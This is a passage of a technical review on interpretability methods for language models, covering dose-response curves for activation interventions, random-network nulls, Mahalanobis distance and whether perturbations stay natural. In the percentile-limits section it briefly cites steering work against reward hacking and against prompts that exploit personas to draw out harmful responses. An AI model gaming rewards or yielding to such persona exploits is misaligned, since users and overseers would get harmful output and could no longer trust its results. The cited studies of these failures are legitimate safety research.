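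The second test used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. With an eight-layer function, alignment with the 410-million-parameter model was nearly perfect before and throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. As training continued, functions with one or two layers also became sufficient, and by the end a rotation was nearly sufficient.

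These results are dose-response curves in which the dose is the flexibility of the function. With the most flexible function, the trained and untrained models both reach perfect accuracy, so a perfect score there doesn't show that training had an effect. With the rotation, the least flexible function, accuracy roughly follows how well the model itself does the task. The evidence for a learned mechanism is that the trained model needs a much simpler function than the untrained one to reach high accuracy.

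Sutter and colleagues hesitate to draw a firm conclusion from this. They find it intuitive to prefer the rotation but have no formal argument for it, and a network might store some variables in a way that only a more flexible function can read. In some cases even the rotation scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it had learned part of the task. Plotting a curve over several levels of flexibility avoids picking just one, but it doesn't settle which level would match how the network stores the variable.

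### Do random networks make a fair null?

One objection is that subtracting the random network's score is too harsh, because the trained network may use the same information. Sutter and colleagues prove that in a transformer with random weights, different inputs almost surely produce different activations in every layer. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight took one exact value, which has zero probability when the weights come from a continuous distribution. The proof ignores rounding and covers the activations at all token positions together. It implies that a random network keeps all the information in its input, so a successful search uses information that was already there.

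A high score on a random network doesn't count against the claim that the activations contain enough information to work out a variable, because that claim is true of the random network too. Interpretability researchers usually make the stronger claim that the network computes the variable and uses it. A random network can't do the task, so if the search scores well on one, the fitted function must be doing the computation that turns two names into the right answer. A trained network's score therefore supports the stronger claim only if the same search scores lower on a random network.

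Even then, the random network's score can't simply be subtracted from the trained network's. In the Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, alignment was perfect before training and less accurate afterwards. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these small models become saturated late in training, which makes information about the input harder to reach. Subtracting would give the trained models a negative score, which can't measure how much of a mechanism they contain. Training also changes the size of activations and gradients, so the same norm budget can allow a stronger intervention in one network than in the other.

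A search can also fail to find information that is present. Sutter and colleagues tested a third algorithm on the task with four objects, which copies the first object and computes the answer from the copy. None of their functions scored much above 50% on the trained network. To find out why, they ran 1,280,000 inputs through the network and found that no two had the same activation, so the information was present. But inputs with the same answer often had extremely similar activations. In the third layer, the smallest distance between any two activations was about 0.0003, while the smallest distance between activations for inputs with different answers was 0.09.

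The number of training examples determined whether the search could overcome this. Accuracy on the training set stayed below about 55% with 1,280,000 examples but exceeded 99% with 1,000. Fort measured the same trade-off between targets and capacity for activations. An experimenter with only the smaller training set and no test set would have concluded that the network copies the first object.

### How different held-out examples should be

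Sutter and colleagues measured the near-perfect alignment with random Pythia models on new test sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When they split the names so that none appeared in both sets, the fitted function failed to generalize, apparently because it had learned something about each name. A test set of entirely new sentences can therefore fail to reveal overfitting if the sentences only recombine parts of the training sentences. CausalGym's test sentences also come from the same templates as its training sentences.

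Wu and colleagues made larger changes to the test examples for Alpaca. They trained an alignment on bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars and tested it on bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. The best accuracy was 0.94 on the first pair and 0.95 on the second. In other tests, they put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The best accuracy was 0.83 in both cases, compared with 0.86 under the original conditions. On the random network, the same kinds of change reduced accuracy to 0.

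This is stronger evidence than the random network's original score. Before the changes, its best accuracy was 69%, not very far below the results for Alpaca. The changes eliminated the random network's result but barely weakened Alpaca's alignment. Changing the answer words is an especially useful test because it reverses CausalGym's control task, which successfully trains a direction to produce arbitrary words. Keeping the direction fixed while changing the words should break an artificial connection to "yes" and "no" but leave a real variable intact. Accuracy did drop at the final token in the last few layers, as expected, since the model has already begun to select its output there.

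Harder tests can also reject real mechanisms. A network may use other directions to handle new names or a new sentence structure, so an alignment that fails there may still correctly describe what happens on the original examples. If the real and null effects both disappear on a new kind of example, the test was too hard to distinguish them, and if both survive, it was too easy.

### Measuring a null curve

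To turn these comparisons into a curve, the search has to be repeated at every dose:

1. Choose the null that matches the claim, such as arbitrary words for a claim about a particular output or a random network for a claim about learned computation.
2. At each rank, norm budget or parameter count, run the real search and the null search with the same objective, number of examples, learning rate and number of steps.
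3. Repeat both with several random starts, and apply the same selection rule to both. If the real result is the best of three runs or the best of several positions, the null result must be too.
4. Measure both effects in log odds on held-out examples, including some that differ from the training examples in a planned way.
5. Compare the two curves at each dose, with a separate correction if the dose was chosen after seeing the results.

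The second step matters because the learning rate can greatly change the score. In Pythia-14m, Arora and colleagues found that DAS scored 1.63 after 100 training steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and 3.91 at 0.005. Someone who tuned the learning rate for the real task but left the null search at a default setting could more than double the apparent gap between the two without any difference in mechanism.

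Step three also affects how many runs the null needs. A single null search gives one draw from a distribution, and the draws can vary widely at low rank or with few training examples. Twenty null runs at each dose would be enough to see whether the real effect lies outside the range the search produces by itself, but not enough to estimate a very small probability. These runs take little compute for rank-one directions, since each run in CausalGym takes only 100 steps. They take a lot for a 4,096 × 4,096 rotation in a large model, where several runs at each of three or four doses are more informative than one run at every dose.

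## Comparing an optimized perturbation with the natural spread of activations

A null curve doesn't show whether the optimized perturbation moved the activation to a state that some other ordinary input would also produce or to one that no input would produce. The perturbation's norm alone doesn't show this either, which is why the orthogonal coding vectors' norm of about 20 was hard to interpret.

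### Five yardsticks

The measures below compare a perturbation δ with activations recorded on ordinary inputs at the same place in the network. The covariance matrix Σ of these activations has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal, and its other entries show which coordinates vary together. The vector u is δ scaled to length 1.

| Yardstick | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the activation's | ‖δ‖/‖h‖ | Much of h may be the same for every input |
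| Length relative to the distance between two ordinary activations | ‖δ‖/‖h₁ − h₂‖ | Some directions vary far more than others |
| Standard deviations along the perturbed direction | ‖δ‖/√(uᵀΣu) | Unusual combinations of coordinates |
| Mahalanobis distance | √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) | Any structure that a covariance can't describe |
| Percentile of the resulting projection | Share of ordinary activations whose projection on u is below uᵀ(h + δ) | Everything outside that one direction |

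Dividing a perturbation's length by the activation's length helps when comparing layers, because activations in several language models grow roughly exponentially with depth, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). But this ratio can understate how large a perturbation is relative to the natural spread of activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small have a typical length of about 56 and are on average about 40 apart. If they pointed in unrelated directions, they would be about 79 apart, so they must share a large component. A perturbation of length 40 is only 71% as long as the activation, but it moves the activation as far as switching to another input does on average.

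The distance between two activations excludes the part they share. However, if a perturbation only has to be no longer than this distance, every subspace interchange passes, including those that work through a dormant pathway, because the swapped part of a difference can't be longer than the whole difference.

The size of a perturbation in standard deviations depends on which ordinary inputs are used to compute them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how well two groups of activations separate along the line between their means, relative to the spread within each group. Better separation predicts a larger steering effect. Suppose two equally common groups have means at −m and m, each with a standard deviation of s. Moving from one mean to the other covers 2m/s within-group standard deviations, which may be 10 or more. But the standard deviation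 of the combined data is √(m² + s²), and the same move always covers less than two of these larger standard deviations.

### Length and naturalness can rank perturbations oppositely

Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with mean zero and variances of 100 and 0.01, and the gradient is (0.1, 1). The table compares the best perturbation of length 1 with the best one at a Mahalanobis distance of 1.

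| | Best at length 1 | Best at Mahalanobis distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (0.0995, 0.995) | (9.95, 0.00995) |
| First-order effect | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Length | 1 | 9.95 |
| Share of the typical distance between two activations | 7% | 70% |
| Standard deviations along its own direction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.95 | 1 |

The two perturbations have the same effect. The short one moves the second coordinate by almost 1, about ten times that coordinate's standard deviation. The long one moves the first coordinate by one standard deviation and barely changes the second. A search that limits the norm would find the short perturbation, while a search that has to stay close to ordinary activations would find the long one.

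The third yardstick does not separate the two perturbations. Projections of ordinary activations onto the short perturbation's direction include about a tenth of the first coordinate, which varies so much that these projections have a standard deviation of 1. A shift of 1 therefore looks normal. The percentile does not separate them either, because if the data are Gaussian, both perturbations move an activation from the median to about the 84th percentile. In general, the Mahalanobis distance is at least as large as the number of standard deviations along the perturbed direction, and the two are equal only when that direction is an eigenvector of Σ.

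### The largest effect within the natural spread

Finding the best perturbation within a Mahalanobis distance r is the fixed-norm problem in different coordinates. Write δ = Σ^½z. The Mahalanobis distance of δ is then the ordinary length of z, and its effect gᵀδ equals (Σ^½g)ᵀz. The best z points along Σ^½g and has length r, so the largest first-order effect is

r‖Σ^½g‖ = r√(gᵀΣg).

To first order, a perturbation with Mahalanobis distance r changes the output by at most r√(gᵀΣg), where g is the gradient of the output and Σ is the covariance of the activations h over ordinary inputs. Since √(gᵀΣg) is the natural standard deviation of the linearised output gᵀh, an effect of size E requires a Mahalanobis distance of at least E/√(gᵀΣg). For example, if a steering vector raises the log odds by 6, and the linearised log odds normally vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, the vector's Mahalanobis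 distance is at least 4. This estimate uses the gradient at one activation for all inputs, so it is most reliable where the gradient barely differs between inputs.

The best perturbation points along Σg, whose entries are the covariances between each coordinate and the linearised output. If the data are Gaussian, the difference between the mean of ordinary activations with above-average gᵀh and the mean of those with below-average gᵀh points in the same direction. A difference of means, which requires no optimization, can therefore be the most efficient direction when the budget limits the perturbation's size relative to the natural spread of activations.

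The √(k/d) law also holds with r√(gᵀΣg) in place of ε‖g‖, provided the experimenter draws the random subspaces after whitening the activations. Whitening changes the coordinates so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.

Rank affects this measure in another way. In k whitened dimensions, an activation's squared distance from the mean is a sum of k terms that each average 1, so an ordinary activation lies about √k from the mean. The next table shows how adding a perturbation with a Mahalanobis length of 10 changes that distance.

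| Dimensions measured | Typical distance from the mean | Typical distance after the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 10.8 |
| 256 | 16 | 18.9 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 64.8 |

For Gaussian data, the distance varies by about 0.7 between ordinary activations at any of these ranks. The same perturbation moves an activation far outside this range in 16 dimensions but leaves it hard to distinguish from an ordinary one in 4,096.

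Letting a perturbation be as large as an activation's ordinary distance from the mean is therefore very permissive at high rank. With 4,096 dimensions, this would allow r = 64 and so an effect of 64 natural standard deviations. Two ordinary activations are about 90 apart in these units, but their linearised outputs typically differ by only 1.4 standard deviations because the difference between the activations is spread over all 4,096 dimensions. Comparing gᵀδ with the natural spread of gᵀh avoids this problem.

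### Estimating the spread

The Mahalanobis distance requires an invertible estimate of Σ, which takes more activations than dimensions. Even then, the smallest estimated variances are often too low, and inverting the estimate magnifies these errors. For Gaussian data, using n activations of width d inflates squared distances by an average factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2). At a width of 4,096, 5,000 activations give distances (not squared) that are about 2.4 times their true values. With 41,000 activations, the distances are about 5% too large.

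The natural standard deviation of the output is much easier to estimate, because its square, gᵀΣg, is the variance of a single number computed from each activation. Two hundred activations are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 5%, but not to construct a natural perturbation. At a width of 4,096, a perturbation in the direction Σg, with Σ estimated from the same 200 activations, is typically 4.6 times farther out than intended.

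One common solution is to keep only the directions of greatest variance. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) measures Mahalanobis distance from the target class in such a reduced space and, for each token, uses the largest steering strength that keeps this distance within a limit. Squared distance is quadratic in the steering strength, so a formula gives the largest allowed value. If no strength meets the limit, the method can use the one that gives the smallest distance.

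Discarding dimensions also hides perturbations along them. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the first coordinate would give the short perturbation a distance of 0.01 instead of 9.95. A researcher who uses a reduced space should therefore report how much of δ lies outside it.

A few huge coordinates cause a different problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In layers with such values, one or two directions explain 50 to 90% of the variance, whereas in models without them it takes hundreds. These coordinates can also dominate a learned vector. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that they account for most of the length of negation directions in Gemma models and make the directions for different languages look more similar. It therefore sets those coordinates to zero when comparing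 Gemma directions.

How to treat large activations when measuring spread depends on how many tokens they occur at. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which appear at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are large at most tokens. In LLaMA2-7B and 13B, the two occupied different coordinates. Suppose a coordinate is 8,000 at one token in a thousand and close to zero elsewhere. Its standard deviation is about 250, so a shift of 250 counts as only one standard deviation, although no input produces such a value. Measuring the spread separately for those rare tokens fixes this. Outlier coordinates in the last layer help models predict frequent words, according to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), so excluding them from the comparison would hide perturbations that use this mechanism.

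Mahalanobis distance also assumes that all points at the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean are equally common, which *Genesis Steering* (2026) states explicitly in a proof about steering. If activations instead lay on a circle of radius 10, their mean would be at the centre, which would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no activation ever occurs there.

Real activations can have curved shapes too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an encoder whose activations for different positions lie on a curve that folds back on itself. Distance along the curve correlated at 0.99 with the corresponding distance in behaviour, but straight-line distance correlated at only 0.06. A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so the activation can leave such a curve and meet it again. *Why Steering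 Works* (2026) allows for this in a model where the output becomes less reliable as steering takes an activation away from the usual states. The paper assumes this decline rather than deriving it.

Finally, values that are each ordinary can be unusual together. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. A base activation at (−1.5, −1.5) and a source at (1.5, 1.5) are both ordinary. Replacing only the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1.5, −1.5), which has a Mahalanobis distance of about 21 from the mean. The covariance is enough to detect this case, but it describes only pairwise relations, so it would miss a combination that is unusual in a more complicated way.

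Giglemiani and colleagues tested such combinations in GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They made artificial activations by replacing the directions in real ones with others that occur about equally often. They then moved a real activation towards each artificial one and recorded the length of the move at which the final layer changed fastest. This length was about 25, compared with 21 when moving towards another real activation. It fell to 22 when they also matched the cosines between the most active direction and the others. So imitating a real activation depends on which directions occur together, as well as on how common each one is.

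### Random perturbations with matched covariance

Most controls use a vector of the same length in a uniformly random direction. Its mean squared first-order effect is ε²‖g‖²/d. If the vector's covariance is instead proportional to Σ, the mean is about ε²gᵀΣg/tr Σ, where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. This mean is larger than the first when activations vary more along the gradient than in an average direction.

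*Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, 2024) compares real activations in GPT-2 with random ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Moving a real activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random one. Real activations were also surrounded by plateaus, within which random changes had little effect. In one test that preserved the activation's length, the output barely changed until the activation had been rotated by about 40°. The random activations had no such plateau around them.

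The comparison of directions had a flaw. Moving an activation towards any target also removes part of the original activation, and that removal may cause much of the effect. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by using the difference between two random activations, neither of which was the original. They tested about 2 million tokens and got these results in layer 6:

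- Differences between covariance-matched random activations changed the output more than random vectors with no preferred direction.
- Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched ones.
- The errors of a sparse autoencoder, which had seemed unusually harmful compared with ordinary random vectors, were about as harmful as covariance-matched vectors of equal length.

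Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the original result about sensitive directions. The evidence for plateaus doesn't depend on that result, because the plateau experiment applied the same perturbations to both kinds of activation. Giglemiani and colleagues again found stronger plateaus around real activations. They estimated the covariance of the 768-entry vectors from 32,000 samples, which should be enough to rule out a poor estimate as the explanation. GPT-2 therefore responds differently to real activations and to Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance.

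Another result seems to conflict with Lee and Heimersheim's. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the gradient is larger along differences between real activations than along covariance-adjusted random directions. But for a fixed gradient g, differences between independent vectors with covariance Σ have a mean squared effect of 2gᵀΣg, whatever their distribution. The gap must therefore come from something else, such as a mismatch in the covariances, the kind of average, or rescaling the directions to unit length. Rescaling could matter if a few tokens with huge coordinates dominate the covariance. Every covariance-adjusted random direction would then point mostly along those coordinates, unlike most differences between real activations.

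Ordinary random vectors can be a strong control. In GPT-2-XL, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that a random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than an anger steering vector of the same length, although the text stayed coherent. Random vectors that match the covariance of the activations are still not optimized, so a null for an optimized perturbation has to repeat the optimization within random subspaces. If the budget is a Mahalanobis distance, those subspaces have to be drawn in whitened coordinates.

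### Limits at natural percentiles

Instead of choosing a fixed strength, a researcher can limit how far each activation moves by comparing it with ordinary ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses three operations, which change the projection p of an activation along a unit direction as follows:

| Operation | New projection |
|---|---|
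| Addition | p + s |
| Cap | the smaller of p and τ |
| Floor | the larger of p and τ |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount s, even one that already has a high projection. A cap or floor changes only activations whose projection is beyond a threshold τ, and sets that projection to τ. If τ is a percentile of ordinary projections, the new projection is a value that occurs naturally.

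Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this to a direction that separates a chat model's default assistant persona from other characters it can play. They recorded 912,000 projections while models answered questions as themselves or in a role, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the minimum. They call this minimum a cap, though it is a floor in the terms above. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this minimum reduced harmful responses to prompts that exploit a persona by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

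That figure is for the best setting Lu and colleagues found after trying many thresholds and ranges of layers on these evaluations. The percentile also depends on the reference data, which included hundreds of characters. In those data, the 25th percentile was close to the default assistant's average, so the floor probably changes many ordinary assistant activations too. They needed to apply the floor to several layers at once, eight in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. Even if the projection in each layer is natural, the whole activation may not be, and the activations across layers may not form an ordinary sequence.

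*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a threshold for the cosine between an activation and a direction for coherent English. The threshold lies midway between the tails of two distributions, one recorded while the model describes a concept and the other while it acts the concept out. The cosine does not depend on the activation's length, so the threshold would not detect a perturbation that only makes the activation unusually long.

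### When leaving the distribution is harmful

Interventions can produce unusual states even without an optimizer. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximations, and interchanging activations using Boundless DAS. They measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance points in one set must travel to match another. In all three cases, the changed activations were farther from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other.

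They also prove that swapping coordinates between activations produces states outside the natural set unless the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. For example, if activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The only convex shapes that avoid this are boxes aligned with the axes.

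Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless to a claim if it doesn't affect later computations. For instance, if a network uses only the sign of a variable, an interchange may combine a value with others that never occur with it, but the output stays the same as long as the sign does. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, as in the dormant-pathway case, or if it sets up a change that appears only in other contexts.

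One of their examples shows how a simple steering vector can activate such a pathway. A small network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active, and to class B otherwise. On natural inputs, only the first two units are ever active. The steering vector is the difference between the class means, and adding it makes the network assign both kinds of class-B input to class A. It activates the first unit for one kind, as some real class-A inputs do, but only the third unit for the other. The intervention looks successful in both cases, but the second case gives no evidence about how the network normally recognizes class A.

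Limiting the intervention to the natural range would prevent the problem here. All class-A inputs have a projection of 0.58 along the steering direction, but the full vector moves the second kind of input to 0.87, beyond any natural value. A floor at 0.58 raises the projection only to that value, so the third unit stays inactive and the answer remains B. The other kind of input starts at −0.58, so the floor moves it farther than the original vector did, and it becomes class A through the first two units. Grant and colleagues get a similar result for the problematic input by projecting the changed activation onto the region spanned by natural class-A activations, which switches off the third unit so that the answer no longer changes.

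The same example shows that an intervention can give the correct answer in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that normally produces class C only above a value of 1. After the intervention, the network produces class C from 0.75. Below 0.75, the intervention appears to work as intended.

Their remedy adds a loss to the training of the interchange. For each swap, they find natural activations that already have the variable values the swap should produce, and average them. The loss penalizes both the distance and the angle between the swapped activation and this average. In the Alpaca experiment described earlier, a small weight on this loss brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

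They also trained alignments on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and sixteen noise dimensions. Replacing the usual DAS loss with a version of the new loss restricted to the subspaces being swapped reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9% with the new loss and 99.7% with the DAS loss.

In a related experiment, they tested alignments on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, runs with a larger earth mover's distance during training were less accurate on the new classes (slope −0.34, R² 0.73). At that slope, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. The runs used three different training objectives, so the relation doesn't show that the distance itself caused the lower accuracy.

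Grant and colleagues suggest a more direct test for cases where a change is harmless if it has no effect on behaviour:

1. Find the natural activations nearest to the changed one.
2. Compute the main directions in which they vary, and project the changed activation onto them.
3. Take the part that the projection removes.
4. Add this part to many natural activations and measure how much the output changes.

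If the output hardly changes in any of the tested contexts, the unnatural part of the perturbation probably doesn't undermine claims about that output. The test can still miss an effect that appears only in other contexts, and distance from natural activations is not generally enough to classify a departure as harmful.

### Natural changes that do damage and unnatural changes that inform

An activation can be natural and still be wrong for the current input. For example, replacing an activation with one from an unrelated prompt produces an ordinary activation but erases the information the network held about the original prompt.

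Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure this kind of harm with almost the opposite of a Mahalanobis distance. They rescale activations to length 1 and, for a change δ, calculate δᵀMδ, where M is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations h. Because the formula uses M rather than its inverse, it gives the largest values to changes in directions where ordinary activations tend to be large. In the two-dimensional example, M equals Σ, and the formula gives a value of 1 for the short, unnatural perturbation and about 9,900 for the long, natural one.

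Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as cost rose across six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with correlations below −0.9. This doesn't show that their weighting is the right one, because stronger steering would raise almost any measure of cost while lowering accuracy. A better test is to compare their method with a version that treats all directions as equally costly. They report that their method steers more successfully than this version while also preserving performance, which suggests that the cost of a perturbation depends on what it overwrites as well as how unusual the resulting state is.

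Unnatural perturbations can still be informative. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds concept vectors to a model's activations at one of ten positions and asks the model to report which one. The situation is artificial, but the models respond selectively. In 180,000 trials per model with random vectors of matched length, Qwen named the right position 0.84% of the time, Llama 6.71% and Gemma never, far below the rates for concept vectors. A mechanism that detected any large disturbance would have responded to both kinds of vector. The random vectors had no preferred direction, so covariance-matched ones would be a stricter control.

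Some causal questions can't be answered without leaving the natural distribution. If the output depends only on the first of the two coordinates with a correlation of 0.99, the gradient is (1, 0), but the perturbation with the largest effect within a given Mahalanobis distance points along Σg = (1, 0.99). It moves both coordinates by almost the same amount, so it can't show which one the network uses. Answering that question requires moving them separately, which ordinary inputs almost never do.

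## What a dose-response curve can and cannot prove

Researchers often take a small effective dose as a sign that an intervention has found something real. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If a network uses a variable, a small dose is enough to change it.
2. If the network has no mechanism for an effect, a search needs a large dose to force it.
3. So a curve that rises early and steeply shows a real mechanism.

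The conclusion that a small effective dose indicates a real variable rests mainly on the second premise, that forced effects need large doses. If that were always true, a small effective dose would rule out a forced effect, whatever dose real variables need. It isn't always true, so researchers who rely on it can accept artificial variables. The first premise, that real variables need only small doses, matters when someone takes a late rise in the curve as evidence against a mechanism. This premise doesn't always hold either, so researchers can end up rejecting real variables.

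### Real variables that need many dimensions

When a variable has two values, such as singular and plural, the average activations for those values can differ along a single direction. With v values, the averages can differ in up to v − 1 dimensions. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies attributes with many values. Its cities lie on 6 continents and in 158 countries, and have 317 different longitudes.

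In one test, Llama2-7B reads "Paris is in the continent of" while part of its activation comes from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part encodes the continent, the answer should change to "Asia", but the answer to "People in Paris speak" should stay "French". The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. Huang and colleagues trained DAS at ranks of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, out of a possible 4,096. Higher ranks, such as 512 or 2,048, scored better for most attributes.

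This result doesn't show that a small rank would fail, because the smallest rank tested was 32. Raising the rank from 32 to 2,048 also gives the search 32 times as many degrees of freedom. A version of DAS that trains on both goals reached high scores with about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160. Another method, which looks for the subspace a linear classifier reads, usually did best at rank 32 or 128 on attributes that such a classifier predicts well. So the best rank depends on the search method as well as the variable.

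Numbers are a clearer case. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, model the activation for a number as a helix, combining a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. This takes nine functions of the number, but the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the numbers occupy at most eight dimensions. The paper fits the helix to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and replaces the activation for one number in an addition problem with the fitted activation for another. The table shows how much each method raised the logit of the correct answer for the new number, at the layer where that method worked best.

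| Replacement | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The actual activation (whole-state patching) | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix achieves 86% of the whole-state effect, while a polynomial with the same number of terms achieves 37%. A single direction could capture only the helix's linear part or one coordinate of one of its circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, and it had no causal effect. This is a fair control because both fits have the same form and neither uses the model's output. Leaving some numbers out of the fit made no meaningful difference.

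Cyclic variables can need more than the two dimensions that a circle occupies. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) finds a plane of activations in which 96% of the variance is between weekdays. But 99.8% of the variation with time of day lies outside that plane, so the arcs between weekdays don't seem to represent the hours between them. If a model treats the days as seven separate values instead of positions on a circle, they can differ in up to six dimensions.

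*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used DAS to find such variables in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, swapping the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". The best rank was 8 for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and ordinary addition, and accuracy on the cyclic tasks exceeded 95%. These were also the highest ranks tried, so the best rank could be higher. The averages for the seven weekdays can differ in at most six dimensions, so rank 8 leaves at least two extra. The extra dimensions may carry differences between prompts about the same day, or they may only give the search more freedom.

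A high rank isn't evidence of a real effect either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the digit carried from one column to the next in addition. The search was trained on 1,024 pairs of problems in each of two versions of a model. It selected 2,137 dimensions in the first and 2,102 in the second, about half the width. On 64 held-out pairs, swapping these dimensions produced the intended answer once in the first version (1.6%) and eight times in the second (12.5%).

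### Forced effects at small doses

The second premise has counterexamples for all three doses. At rank one, DAS made a model continue sentences about John and Jane with "dog" and "give". More than 800 orthogonal vectors, each of rank one, made a small chat model write code, and they can't all be the direction the model uses. One direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation when the other directions have the opposite effect on the answer.

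A large effect from an intervention with a small norm does not prove that there is a mechanism behind it, because even a short perturbation along the gradient can have a large effect without one.

Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gain from full fine-tuning. In that case the ability was real, but a random choice of parameters can't show where in the model it is located. An effect that rises early as the number of trained parameters grows is therefore better evidence that the model has an ability than that those parameters are part of the ability's mechanism.

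Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) used a linear map, the rotation from DAS combined with a stretch along perpendicular axes, and still found features that produce the right behaviour through spurious pathways. This happened even though the training data included pairs of inputs that share the feature, for which a swap should change nothing.

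### The repaired inference

Success with a small dose is evidence of a mechanism only if the same search, at the same dose, would seldom do as well when no mechanism exists. The evidence is therefore the gap between the real curve and the null curve at equal dose, measured on held-out examples. Two conditions limit how much of this gap counts: the effect should be no larger than that of whole-state patching at the same place, and the changed activations should stay within the range that ordinary inputs produce.

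In CausalGym, DAS scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, but most of this apparent advantage disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz subtracted the control-task score from both. On the median task, DAS's selectivity was between 0.52 and 1.70 times that of whole-state patching, depending on the model, and it was higher only in the two smallest of nine models.

The whole-state effect must be measured at the same place as the learned effect. The total effect of switching the input is not always a substitute, because patching a single place can have a larger effect. In Pythia-410m, patching the whole state at the adjective and verb of a movie review moved the answer by 120% of the total effect in layer 14 and 122% in layer 15. A learned effect of 110% there would not be inflated, because it would still be smaller than the whole-state effect.

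In RAVEL, whole-state patching sets a ceiling only on the part of the score that measures how often the intended attribute changes. The score also rewards leaving other attributes alone. Copying the full activation changes all of a city's attributes at once, so it scores only 40.5% on entities absent from training. The version of DAS trained on both goals can therefore score higher, at 60.1%, without the result being inflated.

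### How to run the sweep

1. Fix the output measure before looking at any curve.
2. Choose one dose to vary and about five values for it, such as ranks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Keep the other limits, the training examples and the number of steps the same.
3. Train from scratch at every value, with several random seeds, instead of rescaling one trained solution.
4. Run the null search in exactly the same way.
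5. Plot three curves: the effect on the training examples, the effect on held-out examples and the null search's effect on held-out examples.
6. Draw a line at the whole-state effect, and mark the dose at which the changed activations leave the natural range.

Several seeds are necessary because a search can fail by accident. Sutter and colleagues repeated their alignment search on Pythia-410m models trained from five seeds. For one seed, even flexible functions found no alignment, although they aligned perfectly for the other four. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to poor training of the function. A similar failure in a null run would make the real effect look more impressive than it is.

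The norm is easy to vary on its own, but the rank and the number of parameters are harder. To vary the number of parameters at rank one, a researcher can search for a single direction inside a fixed m-dimensional subspace and change m. Raising the rank of a learned subspace, however, also raises its degrees of freedom. Searching in a smaller space as the rank grows can offset this. For example, choosing a 1-dimensional subspace of a 1,025-dimensional space, a 4-dimensional subspace of a 260-dimensional space or a 16-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space takes 1,024 degrees of freedom each time. But if the smaller space is random, it also contains less of the gradient, which itself lowers the effect.

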